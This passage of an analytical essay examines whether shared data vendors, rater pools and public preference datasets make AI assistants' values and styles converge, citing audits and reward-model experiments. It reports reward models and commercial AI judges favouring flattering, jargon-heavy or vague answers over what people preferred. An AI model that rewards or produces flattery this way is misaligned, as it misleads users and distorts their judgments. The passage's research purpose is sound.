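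Even so, some raters have almost certainly worked for several developers. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not how many have worked for more than one. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to a first-person account that Longreads excerpted. According to Dzieza, about six AI companies buy this data in bulk. If each of Fowler's four platforms was equally likely to be serving any of the six, the chance that all four had the same customer would be 1 in 216. Some developers buy much more than others, so the true chance is higher, but probably still small.

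The secrecy also affects the labels, because raters who don't know the customer can't try to guess what Anthropic or Meta would want and have only the guidelines and their own judgment. It also makes overlap hard to study from outside, since raters can't name their customers in a survey.

### What the guidelines decide

In July 2025, after a reporter asked about it, Surge took down an 83-page set of safety guidelines that anyone with the link could read. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), the guidelines say a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may answer "how do people break into office buildings?" in general terms. It may explain how companies manufacture guns, but not how to make one with a 3D printer. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but may tell an inoffensive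 joke about gay people. Raters should mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety.

Few people would arrive at all of these rules on their own, so raters who follow them should agree with one another more often than raters who rely on common sense. The rules also change, and according to the document's introduction, most of the changes in this version let chatbots do more than before. A rater could have marked the same answer unsafe under the old version and acceptable under the new one without changing their mind. But the introduction also warns raters that if they mark something as unsafe when they personally think it is fine, they may be misreading the rules, so their own views still matter even where a rule exists.

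Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and only for internal research. It was last updated in July 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Inc. describes the guidelines as instructions for contract workers but doesn't link them to any customer's model, so they are better evidence of how detailed such rules can get than of what any particular assistant learned.

Sharing a data-labeling company matters more if that company writes the raters' instructions. Christian and colleagues say the developer usually writes them, but Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* reports an exception, a Surge spreadsheet of websites that raters should use or avoid while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Raters could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, but not The New York Times or Reddit.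 Anthropic said that its vendor had made the list "without our involvement". If Surge gave the same list to raters on other customers' projects, several assistants could have learned to treat the same sources as reliable, though the article doesn't show that Surge did this.

Labeling companies also handle material that differs by customer. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that Scale left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in publicly accessible documents.

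### The same rater, opposite labels

Suppose a user asks whether to take a vitamin D tablet in the morning or with dinner. In answer A, the assistant says it can't give medical advice and suggests asking a healthcare professional. In answer B, it recommends taking the tablet with a meal that contains some fat.

Surge's guidelines prohibit medical advice in all cases and offer a disclaimer much like answer A, so a rater who considers the question medical would have to choose A. The same rater would probably choose B under Anthropic's 2022 instructions for the helpfulness task, which called for the kind of help a friend or an expert would give. Two developers could therefore have opposite labels for the same prompt and answers.

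Other documented rules differ at least as much. Marketing AI Institute, summarizing a Reuters investigation, describes a 200-page internal guide in which Meta allowed its chatbots to make false medical claims if they avoided certain language or added a disclaimer. Meta confirmed that the guide was authentic and said it was revising the guide, but the summary doesn't show that raters used it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

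Opposite rules produce opposite labels only if raters follow them. Suppose developer 1 requires answer A and developer 2 requires the more useful answer, B. Raters follow the rule with probability f and otherwise go by their own taste, choosing B 80% of the time. The chance that a rater chooses A is then f + 0.2(1 − f) for developer 1 and 0.2(1 − f) for developer 2.

| How often raters follow the rule | Developer 1: choose A | Developer 2: choose A | Answers the two reward models favor |
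|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 2% | A and B |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | A and B |
| 20% | 36% | 16% | B and B |
| Never, or no rule exists | 20% | 20% | B and B |

In this example, if raters follow the rule less than 37.5% of the time, both reward models score B higher, even though developer 1 asked for A. The last row also applies to a request that the guidelines don't cover. If neither developer has a rule about tact and candor, the raters' own tastes determine how both assistants respond to the wedding speech.

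The real value of f is uncertain. InstructGPT's raters, whom OpenAI screened and gave detailed instructions, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure doesn't measure compliance, because two raters can agree while both ignore a rule, or disagree about something that no rule covers. HH-RLHF's workers rewarded dead web links, which is more direct evidence that f is below 1.

Working conditions make it harder for raters to follow instructions. In the survey from Communications Workers of America, 87% of workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. Mercor's workers complained to Dzieza about contradictory instructions from inexperienced managers. One recalled asking for guidance and getting a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, along with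 advice to use their own judgment. Raters in that position probably rely on their own habits or on whatever they think a reviewer will accept. They are likely to follow a flat ban on medical advice more reliably than a request for empathy, because the ban is easy to remember and check.

### Are developers growing apart?

Edwin Chen, Surge's chief executive, once expected all models to end up behaving alike. In an interview on Lenny's Podcast, *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), he said he had since realized that "the values that the companies have will shape the model". He gave the example of spending 30 minutes with Claude perfecting an email that hardly mattered, going through some 30 versions. One developer might want an assistant that always offers another improvement, while another might want one that tells the user to send the email and get on with the day.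 Chen expects assistants to differ for the same reason that Google, Facebook and Apple would each build a different search engine.

Developers also make many smaller choices, such as how much human data to use, what to ask raters for and whether a web page should be minimalist or full of animation. In a later interview with Every (2026), Chen said that the people in charge of each product determine what its model optimizes for. By then, a newer Claude model had told Chen, after about three turns, to stop polishing an email.

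If this is right, a developer can hire the same raters as its competitors and still get the behavior it wants by asking them to reward different things. Chen has a clear interest in that conclusion, because Surge's customers compete with one another and wouldn't like to hear that their supplier makes their products more alike. Chen's examples are also anecdotes about how assistants behave, and they don't measure whether the assistants have become less alike.

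The opposing view is that a labeling company's pool, training and quality checks carry the same habits into every customer's data. Chen's account of Surge gives this view some support. Surge collects thousands of signals about its workers, including their keystrokes, speed and reviews, and trains models on their work to see whether the models improve. It uses the results to decide which workers are good enough for each project. In an eight-line poem about the moon, Surge looks for subtle imagery, surprise and emotional effect, and Chen doesn't want raters who only check the line count and the subject. If Surge picks poetry raters by that standard, every customer who orders poetry ratings will tend to get people who like subtle imagery.

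Checking raters against one another favors people with majority tastes, and Chen argues that this method fails for complex work such as poetry, according to Weights & Biases' *The startup powering the data behind AGI*. Surge may therefore keep some unusual raters whom this method would remove, but its other checks still select for what Surge considers good.

Surge can also make its customers' models more alike, even when different raters work on them. Its researchers show customers where their models lag behind competitors' and design datasets to improve them. Chen writes analyses of new models and sends them to customers. A developer who learns that a rival's assistant is better at ending pointless conversations may decide to copy that behavior.

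Chen also complains that developers compete for rank on the same public leaderboard, LM Arena, where hurried voters reward emojis, formatting and length. This competition pushes assistants toward similar answers even if their developers have different values, and regardless of who labels the data.

The evidence on compliance supports Chen best where a developer knows what it wants and can write a rule that raters can easily apply. An instruction to prefer the answer that ends the email session could work with almost any rater pool. The case for common habits is stronger where a preference is hard to write down, because the developer then depends more on the people its supplier selects. Even a developer with a firm view would struggle to specify how much bluntness is too much in the wedding speech, and Chen's own standard for poetry can't be reduced to a checklist either.

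### When raters ask a chatbot

Human raters may submit labels that a chatbot produced. Data companies forbid this, according to Dzieza, and employees say they constantly struggle to screen out AI-written work. One retail expert had to write prompts that a model would fail on, and the target time fell from eight hours per task to three and a half. The expert turned off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help, and had another chatbot check whether the result sounded human.

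Some projects let annotators use AI. In Skywork's second project, the guidelines for human annotators covered the use of language models. Liu and colleagues gave AI judges the same guidelines without those passages.

Measured rates of chatbot use come from crowd-work platforms, where the incentives are similar but the screening is often lighter. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of MTurk workers used language models for a summarization task. HH-RLHF's MTurk workers made their choices before ChatGPT existed. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-generated answers in survey studies from after 2022 than in earlier ones. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on a major platform admitted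 using language models for open-ended survey questions.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and found a large difference in suspected AI use. They flagged people who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, so studies that rely on admissions may miss some use.

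The flagged answers were more alike in meaning than the others, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35, where 1 is the maximum. Asked about an ideal dinner guest, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist or technologist, compared with only one of the other 153. But 41 of the 46 came from MTurk, while nearly everyone else came from Prolific, so the comparison is largely between two platforms. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

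When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave irrelevant or one-word answers. Such measures would do even less for preference labels, because a rater can show a chatbot a screenshot of two answers, ask which is better and click on its choice without pasting anything. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tests ways to catch unreliable labelers, partly on preference comparisons, but it uses simulated bad labelers, so it can't show how common real ones are.

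Chatbot use could make labels more alike even for developers who share no raters. Suppose one developer's raters choose the tactful answer about the wedding speech 70% of the time, and another's choose it 45% of the time. Without the developers' knowledge, some raters in both pools then start passing the question to the same chatbot, which always chooses the tactful answer. If the chatbot supplies 8% of the labels, the shares become 72% and 49%, and the two reward models still favor different answers. If it supplies 33%, the shares become 80% and 63%, and both models favor the tactful answer.

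## What audits find that the datasets reward

Researchers can examine the finished labels for what they reward, whether people or AI models chose the answers. Most compare chosen answers with rejected ones to find recurring differences. These differences may come from random error, a stylistic preference, such as for bullet points, or a moral judgment, such as when an assistant should refuse. The evidence that datasets agree is strongest for style, while some widely used datasets contradict each other on moral questions.

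### Helpfulness and safety in UltraFeedback

*Helpful or Safe?* used reward models to rescore 500 UltraFeedback pairs and test what the dataset's chosen-or-rejected labels favor. A Skywork model trained without UltraFeedback scored the chosen answer higher in 73.0% of pairs, and ArmoRM's overall score did in 74.6%. ArmoRM's separate safety score agreed with the labels in only 45.2%. The paper interprets the labels as reflecting one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not quality in general.

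Random guessing would match about 250 of the 500 labels. The safety score matched 226, and guessing would produce a result at least that far from 250 only about 3% of the time, so the scorer probably tended to oppose the labels. That tendency could be slight across all 500 pairs or strong on a few of them. A scorer that guessed on 90% of the pairs and opposed the label on nearly all the others would also match about 45% of the labels. The difference may come from something other than safety. For instance, a safety scorer might rate short answers higher because they contain less that could be harmful, while GPT-4 rated detailed ones higher. Their disagreement on the vitamin D question would then be about length.

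In an informal test, ArmoRM's safety score ranked the right answer higher 87–95% of the time when the choice was whether to refuse a dangerous or offensive request. But UltraFeedback's makers didn't deliberately include safety conversations, so most of its pairs contain little for a safety scorer to measure. The 45.2% is therefore weak evidence of a value choice. A better test would have people judge only the pairs in which one answer is harmful.

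The agreement between the two general scorers may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because ArmoRM was probably trained partly on UltraFeedback's own ratings. The Skywork figure is more independent.

### What HH-RLHF's labels teach

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied HH-RLHF using two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both had been trained on three other datasets, but only one had also been trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo mark every answer for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoilers" that a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. The researchers estimated how much each feature added to an answer's score with the prompt and the other features held constant.

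Harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points without HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 points with it, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the dataset trains a reward model to favor harmless answers, not just fluent ones.

The reward model trained on HH-RLHF gave the rejected answer the higher score in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on only 34% of the pairs where both reward models disagreed with them, compared with 86% where both reward models agreed with them. Some of the labels that the reward models disagreed with may be mistakes, but the AI models may also all favor qualities in an answer that the raters didn't.

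GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same marks for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs. These yes-or-no marks are crude. Both replies about the wedding speech would count as helpful and harmless, so the marks would not reflect the choice between tact and candor. Revel and colleagues also found that some marks changed when they used a different language model.

The informal test of ArmoRM included 800 pairs from HH-RLHF. Of ArmoRM's 19 scores, only readability reached the test's passing mark, which was matching the raters' choices at least 65% of the time. A few others did better than chance, but the helpfulness score matched only 43%. These poor results don't mean that HH-RLHF's raters ignored helpfulness. The test treated helpfulness labels and red-teaming labels alike, although Bai and colleagues had already found that a model trained on one kind can do worse than chance on the other.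 The scores also did much better on cleaner data. The verbosity score, for example, went from 39% on HH-RLHF to 95% on HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in verbosity.

### Topics are not preferences

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for a wider range of values. They drew up seven categories from journals in philosophy and related fields, and five researchers sorted 6,501 HH-RLHF texts into them. A classifier trained on those labels then sorted the whole dataset. People checked 500 of its decisions and found 84% correct.

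In the hand-sorted sample, 37% of the texts were about seeking information, 31% about wisdom or knowledge, and only 3% about justice and rights. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will handle questions about rights badly.

The chosen and rejected answers contain almost the same mix of values, though, so the results provide little evidence of what the raters preferred. Wisdom and knowledge accounts for 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights accounts for 1.76% of both. If raters had favored answers that showed more concern for justice, its share would be higher in the chosen texts.

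The category *Value Imprint* assigns seems to depend mainly on the user's request, which is the same for both answers. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel is classed as wisdom and knowledge, and a different answer would hardly change that. The classifier also processed no more than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so in a long conversation it may never have reached the answers being compared. *Value Imprint* is therefore more useful as a description of what HH-RLHF's workers talked about than of which answers they preferred. Developers who train on the dataset get few examples about justice, so their assistants' views on it must come mostly from elsewhere.

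For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 chosen answers from the red-teaming data and assessed whether each was a good response to a bad request.

| Type of chosen answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: fails to respond properly, for instance by repeating the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful: goes along with the request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

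Bai and colleagues had warned that good replies were scarce in this part of the data, and these figures show how scarce they were. A chosen answer only had to be less harmful than the alternative, so the figures don't show that raters liked harmful answers. Chehbouni and colleagues classified the replies themselves, and other readers might classify some of them differently, but the acceptable share is so small that it would still be small after moderate disagreement.

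Among the words for social groups counted in the prompts, "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-teaming part, while "American" and "old" were more common in the helpfulness part. A reward model could learn from this pattern to associate certain groups with danger, even though no rater had to make that judgment.

### How noisy the labels are

Some labels are wrong. To test how much that matters, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of pairs and trained reward models on the altered data. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters kept 93.3% of its original accuracy on UltraFeedback and 78.9% on HH-RLHF. The chat version of the same model kept 93.6% and 92.7%, so sensitivity to noise depends on the starting model as well as the data.

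Random errors do limited damage because they weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose 70% of raters choose the tactful reply about the wedding speech. If 30% of the labels are swapped at random, the tactful reply's share falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. The score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.32, but the tactful reply still scores higher.

As Shen and colleagues added errors to HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the predictions of models trained on HH-RLHF were quicker to approach 50% than those of models trained on UltraFeedback. They take this as a sign that HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with. Its paired answers are also more similar to each other, which gives raters less to choose between. Wang and colleagues point out that in the same experiments, the Llama 2 chat model got less than 55% of RewardBench's hard chat comparisons right after training on either dataset. They attribute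 this to noisy labels. But a low score on someone else's test can also mean that the test rewards different things than the datasets do.

None of these measurements can distinguish careless raters from raters who consistently want different things. The difference matters for homogenization because careless errors in two separately collected datasets would make the developers' reward models less alike. Developers who download the same dataset get the same errors, but random errors don't train their models toward a common value.

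### What datasets share and where they conflict

An audit of one dataset can't show whether its preferences are unusual. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied one method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding. The method has three steps:

1. A text-embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks down the difference between the two answers in a pair into a few recurring features, about four per pair out of 32.
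2. GPT-5 reads examples and describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers drop descriptions that fail a check on other pairs.
3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, allowing for differences in length.

These simple features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a full reward model did. Some raters for Community Alignment, a dataset collected to cover a range of values, had explained their choices in writing. At least one of a pair's active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which used the same approach on six datasets, also found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of what could be predicted.

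Raters consistently preferred direct answers that stayed on the subject and structured formatting over plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points.

Most other preferences depended on the dataset.

| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
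| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| LMArena (votes on a public leaderboard) | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM (conversations about values and contested topics) | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
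| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The clearest moral conflict is over refusals. HH-RLHF's raters tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's voters often chose unsafe answers over refusals. This doesn't prove that the groups had different morals, because they had different tasks. Anthropic told its red-teamers to identify the more harmful answer, whereas LMArena's voters judged replies to their own requests. The same person might well have chosen differently in the two settings.

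The datasets also differ in how they reward tact and candor. Reddit's voters favored answers that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences, while Community Alignment's raters disliked them. An assistant trained on Reddit's votes might tell the user's friend that her speech drags, while one trained on Community Alignment might praise the speech's warmth.

The answers people choose between also limit what a model can learn from a dataset. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and these answers differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately different values, so people chose between, for example, practical steps and advice about mindset.

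All of these figures are correlations, and some are easy to misread. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned sustainability had a 34-point lower chance of winning, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the mentions were mostly irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability. *Where do LLM values come from* tried to predict from the data alone how training would shift a model's values, partly by comparing chosen with rejected answers, and describes its results as somewhat inconclusive.

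The evidence for a common style is therefore stronger than the evidence for common moral judgments. But these datasets come from different people on different sites, who apparently liked lists and direct answers without sharing an employer or a set of labels, so developers would probably have rewarded both habits even if each had collected its own data. In Community Alignment, however, an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to lists.

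### When reward models exaggerate a style

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) tested five stylistic features by changing one at a time. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to be longer, more structured, heavier on jargon, more flattering or vaguer. To keep the comparison fair, GPT-4o then rewrote that version back into a plain one, so that both answers being compared were rewrites. For each feature, three people compared the two versions for 100 questions, and the majority decided which was better.

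The researchers report how often a model prefers the exaggerated version (skew) and how often its choice differs from the human majority's (miscalibration). Choosing at random would give a miscalibration of about 50%.

Reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. People mostly preferred the structured version too, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The average disagreement rate across all five habits was 39.4%.

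All four reward models were trained on a version of Skywork's first dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the same preferences in 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The reward models favored jargon much more strongly than the data did, which suggests that training can turn a slight preference in the data into a strong one.

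*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes these labels as human choices, but ArmoRM, another reward model, labeled most of Skywork's original set. The 65.5% figure may therefore partly reflect ArmoRM's scores.

The experiment didn't include reward models trained on different data, so it can't show how much of the exaggeration comes from Skywork's dataset. Three commercial models used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had some of the same biases. They chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Their developers haven't said that they used Skywork's data, and the models' preference for flattery could have many causes.

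Changing the data changes which answers the reward models score highly. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and flattery, where the correction went too far.

### Quirks that reward models memorize

A reward model can also learn things about a dataset that have nothing to do with good answers. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured this by training the same small Llama model 25 times on different parts of a dataset, with each pair of answers included in 20 runs and left out of five. A pair's memorization score is how much more probability the reward models gave the rater's choice when they had trained on that pair. For example, if the probability was 0.95 with the pair and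 0.60 without it, the score would be 0.35. The researchers then looked for features that predicted high scores.

One audit used PRISM and Community Alignment, not HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written each answer. The reward models were not given this information, but they learned to recognize the models' styles and which ones people usually liked. When a rater preferred an answer from a less popular model, the reward models tended to get the choice wrong unless they had already seen it.

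In Community Alignment, the reward models did noticeably worse on unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the subjects they discussed, and concluded that the models had memorized a trace of how the dataset was put together. These raters may instead have wanted different things, in which case the models had failed to learn a real preference.

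The reward models applied a general rule favoring longer answers and answers that do what the user asks, and they had to memorize the exceptions. A short answer or a refusal that a person preferred would often score badly if it wasn't in the training data.

These are associations, and the individual scores are rough because each pair has only five held-out results. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

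UltraFeedback may allow a similar shortcut, though none of these studies ran the same test on it. GPT-4 rated the answers from OpenAI's models highest in that dataset, so a reward model could do well on it partly by recognizing OpenAI's style. Developers who trained on those labels might then all favor that style, even on questions where another model's answer was better.

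## Experiments that vary the dataset and the base model

Auditing a preference dataset can show that it rewards lists or refusals, but not how similar two developers' reward models will be after training on it, because each developer's base model has its own biases. To separate the effects of the data and the base model, researchers train several base models on the same preference pairs, then repeat the training with different pairs. Comparing whether the reward models are more alike when they share data or when they share a base model should show which has the larger effect.

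### One-word answers

Christian and colleagues asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer and then ranked the tokens, which identifies the highest-scoring single-token answer with certainty.

They used two word lists from psychology to turn the ranks into a measure of values. One list contains agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", which concern a person's own goals. The other contains communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", which concern relationships.

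The researchers first compared ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, using 54 versions of the question. Half of the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computing time, they scored only words from the lists for most of this comparison. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, so the models weren't simply giving high scores to familiar words.

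The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, measured as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. With bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.40 means that a random value from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference also appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which on average included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based ones.

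The evidence from a separate dictionary of moral words was weaker. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both when asked for the best thing and when asked for the worst, so the higher ranking is little evidence that they favor authority.

The ten models differed in size as well as base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. But Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models gave these words, including the pretrained versions, which had no preference training.

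The researchers also compared larger models by adapting the formula behind DPO, which treats the change in a model's probabilities as a reward. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the score is ½(p + q) × ln(q/p). The factor ½(p + q) keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the result. If Llama answered "Freedom" half the time and Gemma a tenth of the time, the score would be 0.3 × ln 5, or 0.48. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap between the two words generally grew with model size.

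### Training different models on the same pairs

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical settings, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained one Llama model and one Gemma model on Skywork v0.2, which has about 77,000 pairs, and others on subsets of Unified Feedback that ranged from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved checkpoints. Gemma's reward model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while Llama's came to score "families" and "compromises" higher and "accuracy" lower. The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, before the gap had closed. Each run made two passes through the data, so most of the change happened during the first pass.

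Narrowing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Larger subsets also meant more training steps, but extra steps had little effect late in the Skywork runs, so the number of different pairs probably mattered more.

The result for Llama and Gemma didn't extend to a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B. The reward model built on it favored communion even more strongly than Gemma's did. Its gap with the other two did not narrow during the Skywork run and was still present after 106,000 pairs.

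Other researchers trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model on about 632,000 pairs from open datasets, then on Skywork's set, and a large gap also remained between these two models. The training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may preserve its leanings too, so we can't tell from these models whether 632,000 pairs would close the gap under ordinary training.

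Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences could be training noise of the kind that *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* measured.

### Did sharing cause the narrowing?

The Llama and Gemma reward models moved closer together while training on the same data, but they might also have done so on different data. Christian and colleagues found that the source of the data made little difference, so a Llama model trained on Skywork's pairs and a Gemma model trained on a similar number from Unified Feedback would probably end up about as close as if both had used Skywork. On this measure, preference training in general brought the models together, and there is little sign that sharing a particular dataset added to the effect.

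One explanation is that public datasets carry similar signals, since their makers often draw on the same prompts and AI judges, and most people value both family and freedom. Another is that the word lists don't capture how the datasets differ. Preference pairs mostly compare full answers, so they may affect the ranking of "love" and "freedom" only indirectly.

One-word answers also leave out most of what an assistant has to decide, such as how to combine praise with criticism in a reply about the wedding speech. Earlier work by the same group found similar patterns in high-scoring answers several tokens long, but those are still much shorter than a paragraph of advice.

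Another limit is that the controlled runs used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters. Larger Llama and Gemma models differ more in their word probabilities, so their reward models might need more than 100,000 pairs to become similar. But larger models may also learn more from each pair. The experiment did not test either possibility.

### A test on which the dataset matters more

For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, the data and the training settings. They used the Tulu 3 mix, Skywork's set and a combination of the two. They then tested whether each model scored the one correct answer highest out of four full answers, a test on which guessing would score 25%.

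The table shows part of the results, listing only the best-performing model for each combination. "Focus" tests whether the reward model scores an answer higher when it addresses the question the user asked.

| Base model | Preference data | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before preference training | Tulu | 74.3% | 71.3% | 81.1% | 62.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B, before preference training | Skywork | 62.9% | 93.7% | 88.0% | 60.7% |
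| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4% | 76.2% | 86.7% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1% | 76.0% | 78.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 60.6% | 83.4% | 83.6% | 71.6% |

The dataset affects factuality scores more than the base model does. The three models trained on Skywork's data score within 2.3 points of one another, while using Tulu's data instead raises each score by 8.5 to 12.9 points. Safety scores depend on both the dataset and the base model. Malik and colleagues attribute math performance mainly to the base model, citing Qwen's strength, but Qwen's lead over Llama is 4.9 points with Skywork's data and only 0.6 with Tulu's.

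These results support the idea that one-word answers miss real differences between datasets. But the test uses questions with correct answers, so it provides little evidence about tact. Two reward models with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. The Tulu mix is more than three times as large as Skywork's set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content.

The base model still affected preferences between full answers. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Whichever dataset they were trained on, reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did. The data had a separate effect, since training on the Tulu mix raised the ranking of Tulu's answers.

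Using a reward model built on a different model from the assistant's can work badly, too. Malik and colleagues used RLHF to train an assistant that started from Tulu. Good reward models built on Tulu raised the assistant's average benchmark score from 54.1 to about 60. Reward models built on Llama Instruct did better on the reward-model test but raised the assistant's score only to between 54.5 and 56.4. This gives developers a reason to share preference data and train their own reward models on it, which lets differences between base models persist.

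*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also found large differences in performance between reward models that were trained on the same small dataset and differed only in their base model. Larger datasets might reduce those differences, as they did for Llama's and Gemma's word rankings.

### Tact and candor during training

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines a choice much like the one about the wedding speech. In its scenarios, someone asks a speaker for an opinion on a cake, a poem or a presentation. The language model is told what the speaker really thinks, rated from one to five stars, and picks one of eight things to say, such as "not amazing".

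The researchers explained these choices with a mathematical model of polite speech. The usefulness of each remark is a weighted sum of three goals:

U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information measures how well the listener can work out the speaker's real opinion. Kindness measures how good the remark makes the listener feel. Impression measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The chance of choosing a remark rises exponentially with U, and the researchers estimated the weights from each language model's choices.

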